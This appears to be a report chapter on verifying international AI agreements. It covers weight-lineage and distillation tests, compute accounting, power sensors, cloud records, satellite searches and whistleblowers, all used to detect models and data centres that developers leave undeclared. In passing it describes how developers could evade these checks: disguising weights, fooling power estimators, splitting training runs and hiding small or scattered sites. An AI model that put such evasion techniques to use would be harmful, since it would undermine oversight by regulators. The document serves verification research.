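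Surprise also helped the inspectors, but only at first. In the spring of 1994 North Korea shut down the working reactor to replace its fuel. Inspectors wanted to select a few hundred rods from known positions in the core and measure them later. The measurements could have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986, as North Korea maintained, or had replaced fuel secretly removed in 1989. North Korea refused and unloaded most of the roughly 7,700 rods in about five weeks. It offered to let inspectors sample rods from the storage pond instead, but by then nobody could tell which part of the core each had come from.

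## Searching available models for traces of undeclared ones

Inspectors in North Korea could compare plutonium, waste and dust, but a verifier of AI models has only the declared models and any others it can download or query. It can check whether the declaration omits any released model. It can also test whether the models it holds descend from an undeclared model or were distilled from one.

### Sweeping the released models

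The simplest search is to list every released model that the rules seem to cover and compare that list with the declarations. Epoch AI showed how to compile such a list when it searched for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold. It reviewed all the recent releases of seven companies known to have enough chips for large training runs, including Google, OpenAI and ByteDance. To find models from less familiar developers, it checked public test results, leaderboards (including two that focus on Chinese models) and the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights.

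Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of three early models believed to have reached 10²⁵ FLOP (GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). On the Chinese leaderboards it used a lower cutoff, based on the scores of models known to fall just short of that threshold. It then estimated the compute of each model that met the cutoff.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the threshold in this way. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. Some of the 33 were also doubtful, since it graded only nine of the compute estimates as high-precision and graded ten as speculative. Where developers had published too little, it inferred compute from performance, which has the weaknesses already described. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average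 factor of 2.2. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of more than four.

A regulator with the same list could ask the developers of the 22 borderline models for figures, though it could not accuse them of anything. It would also have to watch for duplicates, because services that resell access to many models often list the same weights under several names, such as a dated version and a "latest" version (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026). *One Token Is Enough* proposes identifying a model by asking it many times, in four languages, for a random number, colour or animal, and recording how often it gives each answer. A verifier could use this profile to avoid counting a declared model twice, or to notice one on sale under another company's name.

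Epoch AI could include Llama 4 Behemoth on its list while the model was still in training because Meta had announced it. So a sweep can find some unreleased models, but only those that somebody has talked about. If the developer of A, B and C has kept quiet about D, a sweep will miss it.

### How weight tests detect shared ancestry

D might still have left descendants, and a fine-tuned model's weights usually keep a detectable resemblance to its parent's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test based on this resemblance. The paper defines two models as independent if each began from its own random weights, so a student distilled from scratch counts as independent of its teacher.

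The test works because the units within a layer of a neural network have no natural order. With different random starting weights, the unit that ended up 17th could just as easily have been 5,000th. The test pairs each unit in a layer of one model with a unit in the same layer of the other, choosing the pairs to maximize their total similarity. If the models are independent, the pairs are in random order. If the models share ancestry, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. With only ten units, a perfectly ordered pairing would happen by chance about once in 3.6 million attempts, and a layer of the Llama models that Zhu and colleagues tested has about 11,000 units.

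The researchers measured how close each pairing came to this order and combined the results across all 32 layers into a p-value, the probability that independent models would match so closely. Of the 210 pairs among 21 public models of the same design, 69 were related. The test found all 69, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, was trained further on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train its ancestor, Llama 2. The test also raised no false alarm for two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different starting weights.

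In a separate comparison of larger models, the test linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Meta's Llama 2-70B. If a declarant's model leaked, a verifier might similarly use a weight test to establish within hours whether the file belonged to a declared family.

*Training Leaves Traces* uses a different comparison. Each layer in these networks adds a correction to the signal passing through it. Multiplying the layer's output weights by its input weights gives a square matrix M that summarises the correction. Part of M looks much the same in every trained model, so the method subtracts it:

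R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The remainder, R, is specific to the model's history. The lineage score is the average similarity between the two models' R matrices, where 1 is a perfect match.

Two fine-tuned models scored above 0.99 against Llama 2, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven unrelated models of the same general design scored near zero. Despite this wide gap, the formal guarantee is weak. The method calls two models related if they score higher than every unrelated pair in a comparison set, and with seven unrelated models that rule could be wrong up to one time in eight. A verifier checking all 190 pairs among 20 declared models would want many more comparison models, which may not exist for an unusual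 design.

Both methods need the two sets of weights, and *Training Leaves Traces* compares only models with the same number of layers and the same width. Zhu and colleagues' second test can compare models of different designs and identify which layers of one came from the other, but its p-values are not exact, unlike those of their first test. Both papers report trials in which related models were disguised without changing their behaviour, and the more robust tests still detected the relationship. Neither paper claims that its tests would withstand every attempt to remove the traces, and a determined developer would have time to practise against published tests.

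When the verifier can only query a model, comparing its answers with another model's is a poor substitute for comparing weights. By one standard measure, CodeLlama's outputs differed more from those of its ancestor, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' outputs did. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) reports the same problem and proposes a better test for anyone who knows the order of the training examples used for a given model, A. Language models retain recent training examples best. If a suspect model gives higher probabilities to text from late in A's training than to text from early in it, the suspect probably derives from A, because an independently trained model would not be expected to show that pattern.

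They tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with one to twelve billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of so strong a correlation in an independent model was at most about one in 100 million. The test also helps distinguish A's descendants from its ancestors, since the ancestors could not reflect the order of training that came after them. It could give misleading results if a developer used the same order for two separate runs. A verifier that required developers to hand over their training order could therefore check a suspicious online service for undeclared descendants of A without seeing the service's weights.

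### What an unexpected relative could mean

These tests can find an unlisted descendant of a declared model if the verifier can obtain it. Finding an unlisted ancestor is harder because nobody outside the developer has it, but two of its descendants might reveal its existence. Suppose the developer declares that it trained B and C separately from scratch, and a weight test shows that they are related. Something in the declaration is then wrong, though the error may not be an undeclared model.

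| Possible explanation | What the verifier could do | Is there an undeclared model? |
|---|---|---|
| B descends from C, or C from B | Check the dates and ask for training records | No, but one entry omits a parent |
| Both descend from a public model | Test each against public models of the same design | No, but both entries omit a parent |
| Both began from the same random starting weights | Recreate those weights from the developer's code | No |
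| Both continue an abandoned or unfinished run | Ask for the saved weights | It depends on what the rules count as a model |
| Both descend from D | Demand D | Yes |

The first four can easily have innocent explanations. A team may start from a well-known public model and forget to record it, and engineers often reuse the same random starting weights to repeat an experiment. The verifier can test most public base models fairly quickly because their weights are available. An undeclared ancestor becomes a serious possibility only after these explanations fail, and even then the verifier has inferred only that D exists, not how large or capable it is.

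This is still the best lead from weight tests. It doesn't require a sample of D, and the developer would have to explain the result. But it works only if D has at least two descendants that the verifier can examine. If C is D's only descendant and the developer falsely claims to have trained C from scratch, the verifier has no second model to compare with C and can't detect the lie this way.

The developer could also make the result look normal by declaring that it fine-tuned C from B. The weight tests would find B and C related, as declared, but they don't show which model descends from the other, and the verifier needs to know that to challenge the declaration. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) tries to recover the family tree of a collection of models from their weights, including which model in each pair is the parent.

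In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer which model descends from which without using the weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model gives to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit some of the rise. If C came from B, C should give B's fine-tuning examples a higher probability than B's own parent does. They built 25 small family trees, mostly of seven models each, and used this effect to infer each model's parent. The better of their two methods was right 84 per cent of the time when they used the fine-tuning examples themselves, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing. With similar examples that the models had not seen, the best result fell to 56 per cent.

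The method assumes that no member of the family is missing. It assigns every model a parent from those available, so if D were the true parent of B and C, it would produce the wrong tree without any warning. A verifier could use the same effect to check the developer's claim directly. If C shares ancestry with B but shows none of B's improvement on B's fine-tuning data, C is more likely to be B's sibling than its child, which would mean that the two have a common parent. In one of the experiments, the inherited improvement was visible in 22 of the 24 cases where it was expected. With unseen examples it was visible in fewer than half, so the verifier would need the fine-tuning data itself. Later training could also have erased the improvement from a true child.

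### Identifying a teacher

Weight tests would show no trace of D if D only wrote the text that trained C. C may still have picked up D's way of writing, but the resemblance is hard to detect. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2 on the outputs of five larger models and tried to tell which of the five had taught each copy. Simple measures of similarity did little better than chance. Typical sequences of parts of speech worked better, but identified the teacher only about 70 per cent of the time on the easiest task, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

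Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself, which they call the reference. They give a set of questions to each candidate teacher and collect its answers. Then they measure how probable the student finds those answers, and how probable the reference finds them:

score = average log-probability under the student − average log-probability under the reference

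The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher. The subtraction is needed because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose the student gives candidate X's answers an average log-probability of −0.9 per token and the reference gives them −1.0, while for candidate Y the figures are −1.2 and −1.6. The student gives X's answers a higher probability, but Y is the better guess because training has moved the student further towards Y (a score of 0.4 against 0.1).

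Rawat and colleagues first tested the method on 19 students they had distilled themselves, and it identified the right teacher from four candidates every time. In a further experiment, 32 training examples from the teacher were enough. They then tested the method on seven public models known to be distilled from DeepSeek-R1, without knowing the questions the models' developers had used. It identified R1 from ten candidates in all seven cases.

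It did so only with R1's full reasoning, the text that the model writes before its answer. With R1's final answers alone, the method was wrong for all seven. Many commercial models hide their reasoning from customers, so an outsider could not properly test whether one of them was the teacher. A verifier with inspection rights could require a developer to run its declared models with the reasoning visible.

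The method also needs a suitable reference. If the declaration names C's parent, that model could serve, provided it had not already learned from the same teacher. Rawat and colleagues had no closely related model to use as a reference for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, so they used the much older GPT-2 XL, and they describe the conclusion as highly uncertain. Their experiments also cover only students with a single teacher in the last stage of training, while a commercial model may have learned from several at different stages.

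### When the true teacher is missing

In all these tests, the true teacher was among the candidates. A verifier looking for D can offer only A, B and public models as candidates, so it needs to know whether the method will show that the true teacher is missing.

The highest score alone cannot show that a candidate taught the student, because one candidate always comes top. Rawat and colleagues therefore added a second step, which measures the margin between the best and second-best scores. They expected a true teacher to score well above the rest. If the margin exceeds a threshold on two different sets of questions, and the same candidate scores highest both times, the method reports that the student learned from that candidate. The researchers set the threshold using students whose teachers they knew.

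They then removed the true teacher from the list and ran the test again.

| Students | True teacher on the list | True teacher removed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Six detected | No teacher reported |
| 19 experimental students, with other students of the same teacher used to set the threshold | 13 detected | No teacher reported |
| 19 experimental students, with no students of that teacher used to set the threshold | 13 detected | Wrong teacher reported for five |

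In the first two rows, the method correctly returned no match, but it used a threshold that the researchers had set using other students of the missing teacher. For each of the seven public models, they set it on the other six, all of which had learned from R1. A verifier who has never heard of D can't do this, because it has no known students of D. The last row reflects that situation, and there the method wrongly identified a listed model as the teacher in about a quarter of cases. Four of the five errors involved students of the same teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, and the experiment had only three teachers, so the true rate for a hidden model could be much higher or lower.

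A blank result is not much more useful. The method reports no teacher whether C learned from D or had no teacher at all. It may even miss a teacher that is on the list. It detected only one of the seven students taught by Llama 3.3, which doesn't write out long reasoning. So the verifier can't infer from a blank result that a model is missing from the list.

A test that names the wrong model as C's teacher might still be useful. The undeclared model D probably has relatives among the declared models, because developers tend to reuse their data and methods. If D's output resembles A's, the test may name A as C's teacher. The verifier would be wrong about A but right that C had a teacher, and if C's entry named none, the developer would have to explain the omission. The developer could still keep D hidden by agreeing that A taught C.

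Tests for other kinds of model also can't identify a teacher that isn't among the candidates. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies the teachers of image classifiers and image generators by giving artificial inputs to the student and every candidate and comparing the outputs. The method only requires querying each candidate, but a verifier can't query a model it doesn't know exists. Wadhwa and colleagues list as a limitation that their method assumes the true teacher is one of the candidates.

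### Is there an equivalent of americium dating?

Americium dating pointed to undeclared work in North Korea without any known sample for comparison. The lineage and teacher tests, by contrast, measure how much two models resemble each other, so most of their results depend on which models the verifier already has. Weights can't be dated the way americium can because they don't change at a fixed rate. How far they move in training depends on the data and on settings that the developer chooses.

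A model's random starting weights might come closer. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that language models strongly favour certain tokens before any training. When they fed random text to an untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters, it predicted the same token, out of about 50,000, for as many as one input in ten. With different starting weights, the favoured token was different. The researchers report that traces of these preferences last through extensive training, and that they can use these traces to tell apart models that differ only in their starting weights.

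This suggests a check that needs no sample of D. The declaration would have to record the starting weights of every model that the developer says it trained from scratch. The verifier could then recreate those weights and test whether C carries traces of them. If it doesn't, C started from something else, possibly an undeclared model. But because the traces persist, if the developer trained D from scratch and then made C from D, C should carry traces of D's starting weights. The developer could then pass the check by recording those weights as C's own. The check would still catch careless or invented records.

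*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) shows how to recover an unseen parent model's weights almost exactly in one narrow case, when the verifier has several models fine-tuned from that parent with LoRA, a popular method that needs little compute. If the recovered model matched nothing on the list, the verifier would have found D itself. This would not work if the developer released only one version of D or retrained it more thoroughly.

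The text used to train C might also help, if the declaration includes it. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a version of their test that needs only text and can tell whether a known model or one of its derivatives wrote it. One variant needs only a few hundred tokens, but the examiner has to retrain the last part of the known model several times with the data in a different order. If D is a fine-tuned version of A, text that D wrote for C might carry signs of A's training, which would contradict a developer's claim that humans wrote it. The developer could again avoid the contradiction by saying that A wrote the text.

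### Contradictions within the declaration

If a declaration gives the dates, data and teacher models for every model, the verifier can check these statements against one another. Some combinations could be true only if an undeclared model also existed.

In the simplest contradiction, a model can accurately describe events that happened after its declared training ended. The most likely cause is a mistake or a later update that nobody recorded, so the contradiction doesn't imply a second model.

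Suppose C's declared training ran until June, the newest document in its declared dataset is from January, and the developer says it had no teacher. If C can correctly answer questions about events in March, the information came from an undeclared source. The likelier source is a few ordinary documents left out of the declared dataset, but it could also be text written by a newer model. The verifier could search C's answers for patterns typical of known models and ask the developer where the information came from.

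Dates can also make sense of a teacher test. Rawat and colleagues found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model released in March 2025, had moved strongly towards DeepSeek-R1 since its preview version of November 2024. R1 came out in January 2025, between the two, so the order of events fits the idea that QwQ-32B learned from R1. (They present this as a possibility and not as proof.)

Suppose the test identifies B as C's teacher, but according to the declaration the developer began training B after finishing C, so B could not have taught C. C may have taught B, or both may have learned from the same public model, and the verifier can test for each of these. If neither explanation holds, B and C may have had a common teacher that was not declared. Nobody seems to have tried to find hidden models this way. The teacher test often errs when the true teacher is not among the candidates, so one such result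 would justify questioning the developer but not accusing it.

A developer may credit distillation when a model seems too good for its declared compute. The reference-based score can test whether the developer has named the right teacher. If C was distilled from A, as declared, C's answers should have moved towards A's more than towards those of any other candidate.

These searches fail if D never influenced a model that the verifier can examine. For example, if the developer used D only to look for weaknesses in other people's software, the verifier could test A, B, C and every public model without finding any trace of D.

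## Accounting for computing power that the declared models do not explain

Training D required chips, even if D never influenced another model. A verifier with no more models to compare can therefore check whether the developer's chips performed more operations than the declared models required. This method, called compute accounting, resembles the material accounting that nuclear inspectors do, but it measures operations instead of kilograms.

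Large training runs need thousands of AI chips, and these chips have few other uses, so a verifier can count them without prying into much unrelated activity. Baker and colleagues also considered counting data, algorithms or electricity. Data and algorithms take up so little space that a developer could hide them easily, and electricity has too many other uses.

The verifier has to check that nobody did large undeclared work in known data centres, where it can take measurements. It also has to check that there are no unknown data centres, which requires searching for them.

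### One developer's year

Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and uses them at an average of 40 per cent of that speed. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chips do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10⁷ = 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If training models A, B and C took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, about 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP remains. The developer may have used it for experiments, for inference (running finished models to answer queries) or for training model D, and the subtraction alone doesn't show which.

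D could be tiny by comparison. Working together, the chips could do 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, in less than three days. A 10 per cent error in the verifier's figure for the year's total is about 1.26 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for twelve runs at the threshold. The verifier could easily make an error of that size by assuming 40 per cent utilisation when the true figure was 44.

Larger violations are easier to detect. A hidden run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 40 per cent of the year's work, far more than a 10 per cent error could conceal. Baker and colleagues therefore think measuring chips from the outside suits agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work. They expect such agreements to become harder to sustain as algorithms improve and dangerous capabilities require less compute.

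### How much an honest developer leaves unexplained

An honest developer could easily have a remainder of three quarters of the total, even though it looks suspicious. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the part that went to the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI, it used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from each model's training compute, typical rental prices and assumed utilisation.

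| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs | Remainder if the example developer had the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent | 1.14 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3 per cent | 1.11 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6 per cent | 9.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The last column multiplies each company's share by the example's 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP. All three results are larger than the example developer's remainder of 9.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the shares leave out inference for customers, which would add to the unexplained work.

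These shares are rough, and they measure money rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers look for bugs. Research therefore probably accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP than of the spending. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one family of models, Hailuo, without which the company's share falls to 12.2 per cent.

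Denain and Wu list small-scale experiments, generating synthetic data and "training models that are never released" among the uses that make up the remainder. An undeclared D would be in the same category as much legitimate work. A large remainder is therefore poor evidence of cheating, and a normal one does not show that the declarations are complete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how the largest developers divide their compute between research, training and inference. A verifier could use such figures to notice an unusual developer, but would need records from the data centres to find out what the remainder consists of.

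### Measuring the work in a known data centre

The natural starting point is a log of which chips ran which job, and for how long. The developer keeps the log, so the verifier needs ways to test it. The simplest is to visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody moves them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report, inspectors could start doing this almost immediately if states gave them access. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the report and advocates an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.)

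To test whether logged jobs took place, the verifier can re-run random segments of them on chips that both sides trust and compare the results. The sample can be fairly small. If 5 per cent of the logged work is fictitious and the verifier re-runs 60 segments, it has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false one. But nobody has yet built a computing cluster that rival states would both trust with their secrets. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might be able to fake results that pass a partial re-run, so the verifier would need further tests of the code and data.

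Re-running a job shows that it took place, but a developer could still exaggerate how long it took. Suppose the developer logs 300 million chip-hours for training A, B and C. Baker and colleagues suggest crediting only the hours that an efficient run would need:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × best achievable utilisation)

At 50 per cent utilisation, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 167 million chip-hours, so the verifier would ask about the other 133 million. But this rule can make an honest, inefficient developer look like a cheat. A developer that ran at 40 per cent would need 208 million chip-hours and could not explain 42 million of them, enough for six runs at the EU threshold. Baker and colleagues would reduce the problem by using a realistic figure for the best utilisation and, if necessary, helping developers reach it.

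#### Power sensors

A verifier can also estimate the number of operations from the chips' electricity use. A small experiment on two linked Nvidia V100 chips gives some idea of the accuracy. The experimenter ran 88 artificial training jobs, used two thirds of them to calibrate an estimator, and tested it on the rest without giving it access to the code. A simple formula based on power alone had a median error of 12.9 per cent. Adding data on memory use and traffic between the chips made the formula slightly worse, but a small neural network that used all these signals reduced the median error to 10.4 per cent.

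The experimenter then disguised jobs to try to make the estimator less accurate. The most successful disguise raised the median error to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimator missed 41 per cent of the operations. If the developer in the example could do that all year, the verifier's total would omit about 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than A, B and C used together.

This test differed greatly from training in a frontier data centre. It used V100 chips, which are several generations old, and its jobs trained on random tokens, whereas leading developers use many thousands of chips at once. The power readings also came from the chips' own sensors, which a dishonest owner might alter, so an inspector would want separate meters. Unintended errors in individual jobs would partly cancel out over a year, so the error in an honest developer's total might be well below 10 per cent. Deliberate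 disguises would all push the estimate down, so their effects would add up.

#### Network taps and chip security

Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data. A network tap copies a random sample of this traffic so that the verifier can check whether it fits the declared job. Capturing all the traffic between chips would require engineers to redesign some of the most advanced and secretive equipment in the data centre. Taps placed further from the chips would be easier to install but would capture less of the traffic.

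The verifier could restrict the traffic instead of monitoring it. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry the text of customers' questions and answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. Such limits would make it easier to believe a developer who says that half of its chips only do inference. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough.

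The most detailed evidence would come from the AI chips. A chip with the right security features could sign a certificate listing the code and data it used to produce a model. The verifier would have to be sure that the developer could not forge or suppress these certificates, and Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Researchers working alone on low budgets have broken security features made by leading companies, and if a flaw is in the hardware, owners may have to replace the chips.

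#### Cloud customers' records

Companies other than the developer may hold much of the evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of these companies also develop models, but their records of outside customers are at least separate from those customers' declarations.

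*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) reports that cloud companies already record who the customer is, what hardware the customer reserved and for how long, how much data moved in and out, and how much energy the job used. Some also record how busy each chip was. The companies do not record the customer's code or data.

Seferis and Fist are mainly concerned with developers that split one training run into pieces too small to report, as money launderers do with bank deposits. A developer could train a model for a month with one cloud company, then move the half-trained weights to another to continue training. A regulator with both companies' records could notice that one customer's jobs followed each other closely. Seferis and Fist would count it as a success if a run that would otherwise finish within 18 months took three years or more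 to complete covertly, because the model would be out of date by then.

Their argument assumes that cloud companies will share reports on large jobs with each other or with a regulator, which they do only to a limited extent today. It also assumes that the companies are honest, which is doubtful if the developer owns the data centres or a government can tell its cloud companies what to report.

### Finding data centres that nobody declared

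All of these methods require the verifier to know where the chips are. If the developer trained D in a data centre that it never registered, the total would omit those chips, and the declared models could still explain all the computing power at its other sites.

One way to look for missing chips is to start with sales. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews Epoch AI's figures for 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but this limit is ten times the number of chips in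 the example.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't tell the verifier where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing just 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. The ownership figures are also less reliable than a register of serial numbers would be, because for the largest buyers of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI combines Nvidia's own disclosures with analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about future chips, because so few companies can make the most advanced chips and their memory that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Inspectors would then need to search only for chips sold before the agreement began.

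#### Satellite images

Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. Epoch AI searches satellite images for cleared land, new roofs and cooling equipment. The type and number of cooling units indicate how much power the computers can use, and therefore roughly how many chips the site can hold. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses images to compare company announcements with activity on the ground at a site in the United Arab Emirates and at xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and reports inconsistencies.

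Smaller sites look much more ordinary. The table below gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions and the time each site would need to reach the EU threshold at 40 per cent utilisation. Sizes are in Nvidia H100s, which are about as fast as the chips in the example.

| Size | Power | What an outsider might see | Time to do 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 100 megawatts | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal | 3 days |
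| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers that look out of place beside a fairly small building | 4 weeks |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 9 to 10 months |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The site with 1,000 H100s is therefore the most worrying for a verifier enforcing the EU threshold. It could train a model above that threshold in less than a year while looking like many other commercial buildings.

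Electricity records have a similar weakness. A power company can see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power around the clock. A 1-megawatt load is even harder to pick out.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity will be the first part of verification to fail as violations require less compute. Their limit of about 10,000 H100s applies when nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that the limit comes from a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may do better.

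A verifier could know a data centre's size and owner without knowing which developer used it. Arrangements between AI companies and data centre owners are sometimes secret, according to Epoch AI, which is quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

#### Underwater and scattered sites

A state might try to hide chips from satellites by putting them under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal such a site, and describes it as unclear whether one large enough for frontier training could feasibly be built. Baker and colleagues point out that the developer might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centres, whose staff could then report the project.

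Scattering the chips across many sites may be a better way to cheat. MIRI has proposed a treaty under which states would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A developer could stay below that limit at every site and link thousands of sites over the internet to train one model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes simulations of this tactic and proposes a second limit, on the total memory of the chips at each site. MIRI estimates that this second limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

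MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret, because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites. That seems plausible for a frontier-size model, but the argument is weaker at the EU threshold, because a run just above 10²⁵ FLOP would need far fewer sites and technicians.

### People who would know

Employees can reveal undeclared work in both known and unknown data centres. Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names in OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, 529 in Meta's for Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice undeclared work, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff.

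The number of people needed matters because one person can be enough to expose a violation. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for 30 people. In practice the chances are not independent, since a developer hiding D would choose people it trusted, keep them apart from other staff and perhaps watch them. The number needed may also fall as AI does more of the engineering.

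Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to make reporting easier. Relevant employees would regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, whether or not they had anything to report, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. There they could read the declarations about their own work. This would be particularly useful for checking completeness, because someone who had worked on model D would see that the list contained only models A, B and C.

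In interviews, the verifier asks questions and looks for contradictions between the answers. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages or break into computers without the developer's cooperation. Their findings are harder to use in public, because other countries may have no way to check them.

Researchers disagree about how far verification can rely on human sources. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence strong enough to be independent forms of verification, and give satellite images only a supporting role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's treaty proposal, would use human intelligence and interviews only to supplement other evidence. It is more optimistic about whistleblowers, arguing that states would probably sign such a treaty only if fear of AI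 were already widespread. But a state that later decided to cheat could pick staff who did not share that fear.

### What could start now

Baker and colleagues group the main verification methods into six layers, each of which could in principle detect a violation even if the other five failed.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Which code and data the chips used | Early versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
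| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Needs research, and the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors, with re-running | More work than the declared jobs explain | Meters exist, but the analysis and trusted clusters need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Undeclared projects or sites that staff know about | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
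| Interviews | Contradictions between staff and the declaration | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | Evidence the developer has not agreed to provide | Already exists, with uncertain results |

The three technical layers can't detect a data centre that the verifier hasn't found. To cover hidden sites, Baker and colleagues would add inspections that track chips from factory to destruction, or chips and servers that stop working if their owner breaks the rules. Governments could therefore start with information from people, satellites, sales records and chip counts, and later add methods that measure computing work precisely.

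Nuclear inspection is another guide to what is practical. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three in detail.

Krawec rates a database of open sources highest for feasibility. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries. Independent researchers could build an equivalent for AI, covering model releases, patents and chip shipments, without permission from any government or developer.

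Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of their compute use, but they could stop at any time. Hardware inventories, which would list every chip and much of the other equipment in a data centre, get a low rating because they would require a central authority with the power to demand them.

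These ratings concern how easily somebody could introduce each tool, not how much it would detect. For compute accounting, the order of usefulness is almost the reverse. The calculation starts with the number of chips, which an inventory would supply. An open-source database contains only published information, so it would probably miss a well-kept secret. Krawec would reply that the tools work best in combination, as the IAEA's do. A newspaper report about a data centre is much more useful if the verifier also has an inventory that doesn't list that data centre.

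### How examining declared models improves the accounts

Forensic analysis can help estimate how much computing the declared models explain. Under a compute threshold, a developer has a reason to understate the compute used for a model, but in a yearly account it has a reason to overstate it, because the verifier will not ask about operations already credited to a declared model. If the developer claims 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for models A, B and C instead of the true 3 × 10²⁶, the extra 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to hide ten training runs at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

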